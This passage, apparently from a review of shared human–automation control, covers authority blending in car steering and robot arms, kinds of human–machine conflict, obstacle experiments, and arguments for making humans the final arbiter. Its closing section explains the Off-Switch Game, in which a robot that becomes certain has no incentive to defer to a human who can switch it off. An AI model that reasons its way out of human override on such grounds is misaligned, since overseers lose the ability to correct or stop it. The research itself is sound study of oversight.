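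Their simulations show little sign that varying the assistance reduced conflict. On a dry road, with the car's mass and inertia misjudged by 5%, the index fell as low as −9.3 with a controller designed without a driver model. Including a driver model raised this minimum to −3.37, and also varying the assistance raised it only to −3.35. On a slippery road with a 25% misjudgement, the minimum was −13.0 with varying assistance and −8.2 with constant full assistance. Varying the assistance did improve a measure of steering workload by about 11% in the dry-road test.

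### Authority as stiffness

Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver's arms and the automation as two springs attached to the same steering wheel. Each spring pulls the wheel towards its own target angle, θ_H for the human and θ_A for the automation, with stiffness K_H or K_A. If the road exerts no force, the wheel comes to rest at

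θ = (K_H·θ_H + K_A·θ_A) / (K_H + K_A)

This is the blending formula again, with λ = K_H / (K_H + K_A), but this driver can raise λ by tensing their arms. In the paper's simulations, the driver's arms have a stiffness of either 0.1 or 1 newton-metre per radian. Against an automation with a stiffness of 0.4, going from the lower value to the higher raises λ from 0.2 to 0.71. In the earlier example, that would move the steering angle from +2° to −3.1°.

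The automation changes its stiffness and damping to minimise a cost with three terms: the wheel's distance from the driver's target, its distance from the automation's target, and the torque between the driver and the automation. It recalculates continually, predicting a tenth of a second ahead.

The general formula includes both parties' errors, but every simulation gives one of them a weight of zero. In a mode called "autopilot", which despite its name yields to the driver, the weights are 0.2 on the driver's error, 0 on the automation's and 0.8 on the torque. In "active safety" mode, they are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Izadi and Ghasemi choose the mode by the stiffness of the driver's arms, on the reasoning that a driver with loose arms is not steering firmly enough to avoid the obstacle. They run each mode with the two parties steering to the same side of an obstacle and to opposite sides, which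 makes four cases:

| | Same side | Opposite sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stiff arms (autopilot) | Automation softens | Automation softens, and the wheel follows the driver |
| Loose arms (active safety) | Automation stiffens | Automation stiffens, and the wheel moves towards the automation's target |

Agreement between the human and the automation does not affect which way authority moves. If the human's arms are loose and the two have opposite targets, the automation gains authority during the conflict, which is the reverse of the scheme that gives it authority when they agree. But shifting authority in either direction breaks a deadlock. When both had the same fixed stiffness, their torques cancelled and the wheel stayed almost straight, with the obstacle ahead.

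No human took part in these simulations. Izadi and Ghasemi gave the automation the driver's exact target and arm stiffness, and they say they set the speed of transfer arbitrarily.

Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, built a system that estimates the driver's stiffness from the sensors in an ordinary power-steering unit. One equation sets the automation's response:

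Z_a = Z_a,0 − κ·Z_d

Z_a is the automation's impedance (its stiffness and damping), Z_a,0 is its normal value, and Z_d is the driver's estimated impedance. The parameter κ (kappa) sets the type of interaction, which the paper calls collaboration, co-activity or competition. When κ is positive, the automation softens as the driver stiffens (collaboration). When κ is zero, the automation does not respond to the driver's stiffness (co-activity). When κ is negative, the automation stiffens as the driver does (competition).

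Treating both parties as springs again shows how much κ matters. If the automation's normal stiffness is 2 units, the driver's share λ is:

| Driver's stiffness | Collaboration (κ = 1) | Co-activity (κ = 0) | Competition (κ = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

In collaboration, a driver whose arms are as stiff as the automation's normal setting gets full authority. In competition at κ = −1, the driver's share stays below half however stiff their arms are. When Nakade and colleagues set κ to −2 in a test car, the driver could not leave the automation's path without reaching the limit of the steering system.

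Collaboration comes close to the scheme in practice. The driver gains authority by steering firmly, and the automation regains it when the driver relaxes. But the driver's stiffness triggers the transfer, and a driver can grip the wheel firmly while agreeing with the automation. Nakade and colleagues warn that automation that takes over whenever the driver lets go could encourage misuse in Level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to stay engaged. They leave the choice of κ to a higher-level controller they did not build.

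Their system can also end a conflict by changing the automation's choice. If the driver steers far enough from the planned path for long enough, the automation plans a new path in the lane the driver has moved to. The two commands then match again, so λ has no effect. In a test with five drivers, this replanning cut steering effort much more than collaboration did.

### Robots that infer the goal

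Many robots gain authority as they become more confident about what the person is trying to do. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalised this approach as policy blending. Suppose someone uses a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of several objects. The robot uses the movements so far to estimate how likely each object is to be the target. It then works out how to reach the most likely one and blends that movement with the joystick command, usually giving its own movement more weight the more confident it is.

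Systems define confidence in different ways. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) notes that earlier systems used the robot's distance from the goal or the probability of the most likely goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. If three possible goals have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, confidence is 0.6 using the probability of the most likely goal and 0.3 using the gap.

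*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) weights the person's command by the entropy of the goal probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. The entropy is scaled so that 1 means all goals are equally likely and 0 means one goal is certain. The weight on moving towards the inferred goals is 1 minus the scaled entropy. If one of six objects has a probability of 90% and the others have 2% each, the weight on the person's command is about 0.27.

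Twenty people used this system to pick items out of a container while the robot inferred their target from their gaze and joystick movements. They took 4.4 seconds per item on average, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two systems that relied on distance. The robot's average share of control was 0.68, compared with 0.23 in the faster distance-based system, yet people's ratings of how much they felt in control did not differ significantly between this system and that one. People's sense of control may therefore be a poor guide to how much authority they have. All the possible targets were on the robot's list, so the test did not show what happens when someone wants something else.

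High confidence is in effect a prediction that the person and the robot agree on the goal. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) points out that this prediction can be wrong, in which case the robot pursues a different goal from the person's. The risk is greatest when the robot's list of goals is incomplete, because the probabilities only compare goals on the list. Suppose the robot lists two goals and initially treats them as equally likely. If the person's movements fit one badly and the other a hundred times worse, the robot will assign the first a probability of 99%, even if the person wants neither. *Situational Confidence Assistance* proposes setting the robot's share of control by a separate estimate of its confidence in the most likely goal.

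People can lose authority even when the robot guesses their goal correctly. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) observes that users often lose control when the robot is highly confident, and that it is hard to find a rule that is neither too timid nor too aggressive. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) compared three arbitration rules and found that operators preferred one that helped them less than another but was less intrusive. Some designers now have the system learn how to weight human and robot input. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains the goal estimate and the blending rule together, so that task performance shapes both.

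### Robots that measure agreement directly

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested a rule that depends on agreement alone. Their robot arm runs on a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each moment, the system measures the angle between the direction of the person's command and the direction of the model's. It passes the cosine of that angle through a logistic curve to get the model's share:

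1 − λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−6·cos θ))

The model gets 99.8% of the control when the two directions are the same, 95% when they are 60° apart, 50% at a right angle, 5% at 120° and 0.2% when they are opposite. The rule has no memory, so a long period of agreement gives the model no advantage in the next conflict. In the steering example, the driver would get almost exactly −6° immediately.

However, the rule ignores the size of the commands. A steering wheel turns only two ways, so the rule would treat any two commands to the same side as perfect agreement. If the driver wanted a 1° correction and the automation commanded 10°, the car would steer at almost 10°.

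Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones, an equal blend and a takeover rule that gives the person full control whenever they touch the controls. Under all three, the model has full control when the person does nothing. Fourteen people tried the rules in simulation and 13 on a real arm, with these success rates:

| | Simulation | Real arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
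| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |

The agreement rule did best in simulation but worse than takeover on the real arm. Each setting had only two tasks, so the results do not establish which is better. In simulation, the equal blend succeeded no more often than the person alone and did not reduce people's workload. Zhou and colleagues think the workload stayed high because one task required people to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model.

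*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) blends the robot's movements with the person's only while the person is correcting the robot, and uses the blended movements to train it. The robot's share of the blend rises with its confidence and its agreement with the person, and falls as the person pushes harder. With perfect agreement and confidence, the robot's target share is about 91% when the person pushes at a fifth of full strength, 25% at half strength and almost zero at full strength. A person can therefore take control by pushing hard, even in the direction the robot was already going.

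The rules covered so far differ in what they respond to and in who gains authority in a conflict:

| Design | What moves authority | What happens in a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and Astolfi | Risk | The automation takes over if the human's action is dangerous |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Agreement in torque and driver activity | The motor's torque drops to a fifth once the index passes its limit |
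| Izadi and Ghasemi | Stiffness of the driver's arms | A stiff driver prevails and a loose one yields |
| Nakade and colleagues | Driver's stiffness and a preset κ | The automation yields or resists, depending on κ |
| Genua and colleagues | Confidence in the inferred goal | The robot yields only if its confidence falls |
| Zhou and colleagues | Agreement in direction | The person prevails at once |
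| Smith and colleagues | Agreement, confidence and strength of push | The person prevails within a few steps |

### Ramps, hysteresis and chattering

A rule that switches authority at a single threshold can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. This can happen in production cars with lane-centring systems, which Nakade and colleagues describe as handing over to manual steering when the driver's torque passes a preset threshold and reactivating when it drops below that threshold. If the threshold were 1 newton-metre and successive readings were 0.9, 1.1, 0.95 and 1.05, control would switch three times. In the steering example, switching λ between 0.2 and 0.8 would change the command by 6° each time.

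Chattering can occur even with a noise-free sensor. Once the motor stops resisting, the driver needs less torque to hold the same angle. The torque may then fall below the threshold, so the motor resumes resisting and the driver has to push harder again. Wu, Zhao and Yu say the main drawback of switching is frequent transfers, which can reduce both driver satisfaction and performance.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for each direction of transfer. The system might give the driver control above 1.2 newton-metres and return it to the automation only below 0.8. None of the four readings above would then cause a transfer. But between the two thresholds, authority depends on who had it before. At 1 newton-metre, a driver who already has control keeps it, while a driver who has been letting the automation steer must push harder to get it.

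*Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, recommends hysteresis for switching leadership between people and AI systems in settings such as hospitals. It also proposes a timer that forces a human review once either party has led for a maximum time. Hysteresis alone would not limit how far λ drifts in a car during a long period of agreement, but a similar timer could.

Blending systems can avoid sudden jumps with a ramp, which moves λ gradually to its new value. Smith and colleagues set λ at each step to the average of its previous value and the target. If λ starts at 0.2 and the target is 1, it goes to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. In the steering example, the command goes from +2° to −2°, −4°, −5° and −5.5°.

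With a gentler ramp, the driver gets control more slowly. If each step kept 90% of the previous value instead of half, λ would take 14 steps to reach 0.8 instead of two. At 15 steps per second, the rate Zhou and colleagues used for their real arm, 14 steps take just over 0.9 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 13 metres in that time, compared with less than two metres under the faster ramp.

A system can return authority to the driver immediately but move it to the automation slowly, as the traded mode in the Delft simulator did. But a bump in the road or an accidental tug on the wheel can then cut off the assistance at once, and the driver has to steer without it until it builds up again.

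## Conflict: its kinds and why a rule based on agreement breaks down

Most of the rules described so far respond to how far the two choices differ or how hard the driver pushes, but neither measure shows who is right. A driver who pulls hard against the automation may be steering around a motorcyclist that the sensors have missed, or towards one that the driver has missed. Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink (2016), in *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine*, point out that conflict is undesirable when the human is right, because it is a nuisance and degrades performance, but desirable when the machine is right, because it can warn or overrule the human.

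### Where conflicts come from

Itoh and colleagues trace conflicts to five sources: intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and action implementation. Gathering and processing can be treated together, since either can leave one party unaware of something important. That leaves four causes, which can all arise when a car catches up with a slow tractor on a two-lane road:

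| Cause | Example | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One party has missed something | The driver pulls out to overtake, but the automation holds the lane because it has detected a car in the driver's blind spot | Alerting the driver to the car |
| Different goals | The automation pulls out to keep its set speed, but the driver means to turn off just ahead | Giving the automation the destination |
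| Different means to one goal | The tractor stops suddenly, and the driver steers left around it while the automation steers right | Picking either side, quickly |
| Different timing or style | Both pull out, but the automation does so earlier and more sharply | A compromise between the two paths |

When the driver and the automation differ on timing or style, a compromise works because any path between their choices is also reasonable. It fails when they steer to opposite sides of an obstacle, such as a tractor. Letting the driver decide makes sense when their goals differ, since it is the driver's trip, but much less sense when the driver has failed to notice a car, because the driver's choice then depends on that mistake.

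### The same force from different causes

A system would have to identify the cause of a conflict to choose the right remedy, and force on the steering wheel is a poor guide to that cause. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues, 2022) simulated a driver's body, including the arms, sharing a wheel with an automated system while overtaking. In one conflict, the driver model overtook while the automation steered to stay in its lane, as it might if it had detected a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. In another, both overtook, but the automation steered more aggressively.

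The automation's torque reached its limit of 5 newton-metres in both conflicts, so a system that measured only the motor's torque would treat a hidden vehicle and a difference in driving style as equally serious. The driver model pulled harder in the conflict over whether to overtake, so a system that also measured the driver's torque would have had some evidence to distinguish the two. But a real driver who strongly disliked the automation's style could presumably pull just as hard.

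The car followed the driver's intended path more closely when the conflict was over style, straying by at most 0.19 metres, compared with 0.25 metres when there was no conflict. In the conflict over whether to overtake, the car strayed by up to 0.64 metres, but the driver model still completed the manoeuvre. If there had really been a vehicle in the blind spot, the driver would have pulled out in front of it while the automation resisted at full force.

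Drivers can also apply torque against the automation when both are steering along the same lane. In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020), 16 people took over the steering on a simulated motorway. In some trials the system asked them to take over, and in others they did so unprompted after finishing a set number of visual searches on a laptop. In some handovers, strong lane-keeping assistance stayed on for the first 2, 7 or 15 seconds. Drivers applied more torque against this assistance if they had started the takeover themselves. A controller that treats torque as disagreement about the path would respond wrongly to these drivers, who seem mainly to have wanted to steer themselves.

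Adding up the conflict over a whole drive does not help much either. In the Delft simulator, George and colleagues found no evidence that the average conflict in torque differed between shared and traded control. Yet drivers reacted faster to the automation's error in the shared mode, and their shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer. (The researchers detected the driver's reaction slightly differently in each mode, so the reaction times are not perfectly comparable.)

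Mismatched labels are just as ambiguous. Suppose a human reader recalls a woman after a mammogram and an AI program marks the image as normal. The program may have missed a tumour, or the reader may have mistaken harmless tissue for one. Or both may have detected the same faint spot, but the reader accepts more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. All three cases are recorded as one recall and one normal. How often the human is right in such conflicts depends on each party's accuracy and on how many errors they share, as the two-judge model showed.

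### One obstacle, three responses

Suppose an obstacle stands directly ahead, and the car has to steer at least 3° to either side to miss it. When they notice it, the driver swerves 5° left and the automation 5° right. A party that hasn't noticed it steers straight on. The system could average the two commands equally, yield to the driver, or hold firm to the automation's choice:

| Who has noticed the obstacle | Average | Yield to the driver | Hold firm |
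| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0°: hits | 5° left: clears | 5° right: clears |
| Only the automation | 2.5° right: hits | 0°: hits | 5° right: clears |
| Only the driver | 2.5° left: hits | 5° left: clears | 0°: hits |

Averaging the two steering angles is the worst response here because it fails every time, and unequal weights don't help much. When the driver and the automation have both noticed the obstacle, one steers 5° to the right and the other 5° to the left. If λ is the weight given to the one steering left, the combined angle is 5° − 10° × λ to the right, and the car hits the obstacle for any λ between 0.2 and 0.8.

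If the automation yields to the driver during a conflict, it stops helping just when a driver who has missed the obstacle needs it. If it doesn't yield, the driver can't correct it when it has missed the obstacle. The two commands differ most, by 10°, when both the driver and the automation have noticed the obstacle and following either command would be safe. They differ by only 5° when just one of the two has noticed it and following the wrong command would cause a crash.

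Following whichever party swerves, because it has presumably detected something, would work for this obstacle but fail when the automation detects one that isn't there, as it sometimes does. The rule would then let the automation swerve into oncoming traffic while the driver was correctly steering straight.

Past agreement does not help to choose between these responses. Before the obstacle came into range, the driver and the automation agreed completely, both steering at 0°, regardless of which one was about to miss it. A rule based on agreement would have given the automation more authority on that stretch of road, then returned the decision to the driver when the conflict began. That is the right response if the automation missed the obstacle, but the wrong one if the driver did.

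Some designs go further and have the automation adopt the human's goal. In *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026) calculate a conflict index that rises when the human's and the automation's inputs point in opposite directions or differ in strength. The higher the index, the faster the automation's goal moves towards the human's. At the highest possible index, the automation's goal moves 2% of the remaining distance at each step. At 40 steps a second, it closes half the gap in about 0.9 seconds.

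In their simulation, the human and the automation steered a moving point toward slightly different destinations. With a fixed equal blend, the point settled between the two destinations and both kept pushing. When the automation yielded, the conflict disappeared. But the index does not account for who is right, so if the driver had missed an obstacle, a strong conflict would make the automation abandon its swerve sooner. Varga and colleagues assumed that the automation knew the human's goal exactly, and they have not yet tested the method with people.

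### An experiment with hidden obstacles

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested what happens when only the driver or only the automation can detect an obstacle. Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle at a constant 10 metres per second along a winding 850-metre track. They were supposed to follow the centreline, which had ten obstacles on it in each run. Two were invisible to the driver and two were undetectable by the automation. Drivers could see the rest from 40 metres away, which gave them about four seconds to react. The experimenters told them about both kinds of hidden obstacle, but not which obstacles were hidden.

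Each person drove three runs under each of three schemes, plus three runs alone:

- **Active Safety.** The driver steered. If the automation predicted a collision with an obstacle it had detected, it took over the wheel, then switched off once the car was past.
- **Autopilot.** The automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel to take over.
- **Haptic shared control.** Both acted on the wheel throughout, and the driver could overpower the motor by gripping and steering more firmly.

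(Izadi and Ghasemi's simulations used two of the same names for different arrangements.) The table shows how many obstacles the car hit:

| | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation | Detectable by both | All obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active Safety | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Autopilot | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
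| Haptic shared control | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

Every scheme did much better than the driver or the automation alone. Drivers alone hit all the obstacles they could not see, and the automation alone hit all those it could not detect, so each hit 20% of the obstacles.

Active Safety did badly on obstacles hidden from the driver because drivers often refused to let go of the wheel. They were already steering and saw an empty road when the wheel suddenly turned, so many held on and either hit the obstacle or only just avoided it. Under Autopilot, the automation was already steering when it reached the same obstacles, and the drivers let it continue.

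Autopilot had the opposite weakness, because when an obstacle was hidden from the automation, the driver had to realise this and press the button. Drivers hit only one of these obstacles, but they left the centreline an average of 8.3 metres before the obstacle, compared with 11 metres under Active Safety. At this speed, that is about a quarter of a second later. They also swung wider. Both schemes were weakest when the driver or automation already steering had missed the obstacle.

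Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control performed best overall, but the collision counts only weakly support this. Across all obstacles, the control scheme did not significantly predict collisions (p = 0.398), so differences at least this large would appear about 40% of the time even if the schemes were equally safe. The schemes differed significantly only on obstacles hidden from the driver, where Active Safety led to more collisions than the other two. Haptic shared control and Autopilot differed by one collision on those obstacles, and by one in the opposite direction on obstacles hidden from the automation. The better evidence for haptic shared control is that drivers deviated sideways significantly less when avoiding obstacles than they did under either alternative.

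The nine collisions with obstacles that both parties could detect are harder to explain. Drivers alone hit none of 264 such obstacles, and the automation alone hit none of 24. If sharing control were no more dangerous than driving alone, the chance of all nine collisions happening in the shared runs rather than the drivers' solo runs would be only about 4%. That calculation treats every obstacle as independent, although the same 11 people drove all the runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues say only that adding a second party can cause errors, much as a back-seat driver can distract the person at the wheel.

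None of these schemes moved authority according to agreement, but the results suggest how one that did would have performed. Between obstacles, the driver and the automation both followed the centreline, so they would have agreed and authority would have moved to the automation. If the scheme then gave the driver full control at the first conflict, obstacles hidden from the driver would have been left to someone who saw an empty road. Drivers in that position hit all 66 of the obstacles they faced. Under this scheme, they could have avoided a collision only if they felt a tug on the wheel before the automation let go and took it as a warning.

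The drivers knew that two obstacles in every run would be invisible to them, so they had unusually good reason to take a tug on the wheel seriously. On a real road, a driver might meet an obstacle they can't see once in years, and an unexplained pull would seem more like a fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that Active Safety might do better in a car whose steering wheel has no mechanical link to the road wheels, because the automation could then steer without overpowering the driver's hands. No obstacle was hidden from both the driver and the automation, so the experiment could not show what happens when both make the same error.

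### When the operator does not notice the conflict

Returning a decision to a human only works if the human realises there is something to decide. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes an experiment at ISAE, the French aeronautics and space institute, in which most operators did not realise this. Thirteen people remotely supervised a ground robot searching for targets. When the robot found one, the operator took manual control and used a video display to identify it.

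While the operator was doing this, the experimenters triggered a battery failure, which made the robot start returning to base by itself. On the screen, a battery icon turned from green to orange, the control mode blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and a message read "Back to base". Nine of the 13 operators missed what was happening. Eye tracking showed they had looked at none of the three signals. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot kept trying to return to base.

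Tessier and Dehais describe a conflict in which the human and the automation could keep taking control from each other indefinitely. They argue that conflict makes people persevere with their current goal and causes attentional tunnelling, in which their attention narrows until they miss alarms. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay cite flight-simulator experiments in which resolving a conflict took up almost all of the operators' attention.

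But the robot experiment does not show that the conflict caused the tunnelling. No comparison group did the same task without a conflict, and the operators were already concentrating on the video when the battery failed. Tessier and Dehais also combined gaze and heart-rate data into a measure of tunnelling, which they plot for two operators, one who noticed the conflict and one who did not. In both, the measure rose during manual piloting and was high when the conflict began. Operators who missed the conflict may have done so because the demanding task had already narrowed their attention.

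In either case, more alarms may not help someone who isn't looking at them. In a second experiment with 11 people, the system replaced the video with a message about the battery failure for four seconds. Nine people immediately gave control back to the robot. The other two said they had understood the conflict but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out. They still disagreed with the robot, but they could now take the failure into account. Blocking a driver's view this way would be riskier, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in four seconds.

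### Negotiating before acting

Another approach is to settle the conflict before either party acts. Frank Flemisch's group in Aachen developed this idea for cars from the horse-riding comparison behind the "loose reins" and "tight reins" described earlier. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues divide driving into four levels. Navigation sets the route, manoeuvre chooses actions such as changing lane, trajectory plans the exact path, and control moves the wheel and pedals. If the two parties agree on the manoeuvre first, their steering commands are less likely to oppose each other later.

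Their prototype scores every manoeuvre currently possible and overlays the path of the selected one on the driver's view of the road. In the loose-rein mode, a driver who wants a different manoeuvre makes a small steering, braking or accelerating movement. For instance, the system interprets a nudge to the left as a request to change lane and displays the new path. The driver can correct the system if this interpretation is wrong.

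*Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, by Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues, describes a related system that chooses the manoeuvre with the most combined support from the driver and the automation. If one wants to turn left at a junction and the other wants to turn right, the system has to choose one of those turns and rule out going straight ahead. This avoids the problem with averaging because the system combines preferences between whole manoeuvres instead of steering angles. For example, suppose the driver's support is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and the automation's is 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right. The totals are 1.2 for left, 0.8 for right and 0 for straight ahead, so the system chooses left.

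Adding up support can select the wrong manoeuvre when one party lacks information. If the driver has not noticed an obstacle and gives straight ahead a support of 1, that exceeds the automation's 0.7 for right and 0.3 for left, and the car hits the obstacle. Altendorf and colleagues therefore let the automation block a manoeuvre, and they recommend sharing information early so that both parties judge the same situation. A driver who asks why the automation isn't offering a lane change may look again and notice the car in the blind spot. The system also has to infer the driver's preference partly from steering force, but the overtaking simulation showed that drivers can apply force because they dislike the automation's style rather than because they want a different manoeuvre.

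There is little evidence yet on how well negotiation resolves real conflicts. Baltzer and colleagues had 20 people drive their prototype in a simulator. Participants rated the comfort of the division of control in the loose-rein mode at an average of 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Baltzer and colleagues did not compare collisions with and without negotiation, and they say experiments are still needed on how the system takes control near another vehicle.

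Negotiation also takes time. Drivers in Maggi and colleagues' study needed five seconds on average just to put their hands on the wheel and press a button when the system asked them to take over. They had no deadline and had been busy with another task, so an attentive driver in an emergency would probably be faster. But a car at 50 km/h covers about 69 metres in five seconds, and the drivers in *Who's the Boss?* had only four seconds from first seeing an obstacle to reaching it.

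The Aachen prototype stops negotiating control with the driver when time runs short. If the driver does nothing as the car approaches an obstacle, the control device gives warning ticks, then vibrates and pushes back with increasing force. Finally, the system disconnects the driver's input and brakes or steers by itself. Altendorf and colleagues likewise say that the arbitrator should trigger emergency braking if the driver cannot react in time, but they also say that a driver must be able to intervene at once if the cruise control fails to respond to a stopped car. The automation needs final authority in the first emergency and the driver needs it in the second, so the arbitrator has to determine which of them has missed the danger without time to consult the driver.

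## Why the human is made the final arbiter

If nobody can tell during a conflict whether the human or the automation has missed the danger, designers have to decide in advance whose choice will stand. They usually make the human this final arbiter. There are at least four arguments for doing so, and only some of them depend on the human being the better judge.

### Knowing more, and stopping a faulty machine

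The most familiar argument is that people know things missing from the automation's model. A driver can see a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, and a radiologist may remember that a patient has a scar from earlier surgery. Teaching the machine what people want would not remove this problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot could have an exact model of someone's preferences and still choose something that the person knows to be disastrous, because the robot lacks one fact.

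But the automation also has information that the human lacks, such as that there is a car in the blind spot. If all mistakes are equally bad, the argument holds only if the human is right in more than half of the conflicts. For yes-or-no questions, that is the same as being more accurate overall, because when the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong. In the two-judge model, the human was right in fewer than a third of conflicts. A less accurate arbiter can still help by overriding only after noticing something specific that the automation could not have taken into account, but a rule that the human always wins doesn't require that.

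Another argument is that a human can notice faults that a machine cannot detect in itself. If a stone knocks a car's camera out of line, the software may make no errors in its calculations and still plot a path down the wrong part of the road. Every internal check that relies on the camera will pass, but the driver can catch the fault just by noticing that the car is drifting. The human doesn't have to be better than the machine at the task. A receptionist who can't read a mammogram could still notice that an AI program had recalled every woman screened that morning.

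*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the main difficulty with human monitoring of computer decisions in 1983. Computers can decide faster than people and take more factors into account, so a person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. That would catch cancer-screening software that recalls every patient, but probably not software that misses an extra tumour in every ten.

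Automation can't always detect its own faults, which is a reason to give the human a way to stop it. The same reasoning supports letting the automation stop the human, since a drowsy driver may not realise how drowsy they are. This argument supports giving the human only an emergency stop, not the final say in every disagreement. Stopping also has to be safe, which it usually is for a program that reads X-rays but may not be for a car that is overtaking.

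### Answering for the outcome

Billings's case for keeping pilots in command applies beyond aviation. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, so if the driver, doctor or captain must answer for the outcome, they should make the final decision. This would hold even if the captain's choices were slightly worse than the autopilot's.

This argument for giving the human final authority depends on the human being held responsible for the outcome. If the law made manufacturers liable for everything their cars did, the same reasoning would favour giving final authority to the manufacturer's software. George and colleagues note that responsibility for automated driving could be spread across governments, regulators, manufacturers and drivers.

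The arrangement may also harm other people. In the two-judge model, the pair makes twice as many errors when the human decides every conflict as when the automation does. A motorcyclist injured by one of the extra errors gains little from knowing that the driver was properly responsible.

A fourth argument is that society owes some people a human decision. A judge who sentences an offender condemns the crime on the public's behalf, and on this view, a program cannot condemn anyone, however well it predicts who will reoffend. The argument has little force in steering, because other road users care whether the car misses them, not whether a person or a program steered it. A woman waiting for a screening result may want to hear it from a person, but she probably cares more about whether any cancer is found. A human who simply signs whatever the program recommends does not meet the obligation,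 because the program has made the decision.

It may be enough to reserve unfavourable decisions for people. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers everyone in the country for accidental injury, took this approach in a system it planned for 2018. According to Zerilli and colleagues, the corporation handles about two million claims a year and accepts around 96% of them. Its software, based on 12 million past claims, estimates how complex a claim is and how likely it is that it should be accepted. The software approves simple claims, such as those for cuts that needed stitches, and passes the rest to staff, who alone can decline a claim.

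### A machine that gains by being overruled

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine that serves a person would do better by letting that person overrule it. In their off-switch game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and acting is worth U, which the human knows but the robot has to estimate.

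Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to U being +10 and a 40% chance to it being −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The paper proves in general that a robot never loses by waiting for a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

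Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 40%. The table adds a more confident robot and one whose mistakes cost more:

| Robot's estimate of U | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | How often the human must be right for waiting to pay |
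| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 2 | 6 | More than 60% |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −10 | 8 | 9 | More than 90% |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9.5 | More than about 66% |

In the first two rows, deferring is worthwhile only if the human's accuracy is higher than the robot's estimated accuracy. In the last row, deferring can be worthwhile even if the human is less accurate. If the human is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 6.6. Out of every 100 actions, this human wrongly stops 19 good ones and rightly stops 4 bad ones, so they are wrong in 19 of 23 conflicts. Giving them the last word is still worthwhile because stopping a good action loses only 10, while stopping a bad one avoids a loss of 100. An inaccurate arbiter can therefore be worth having when stopping a good action loses little and the machine's rare mistakes do great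 harm.

In the paper's fuller version, U can take any value, and the robot's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. With a perfect human and a mean estimate of 1, the gain is 0.08 if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.40 if it is 2. The gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain, and a completely certain robot has no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake.

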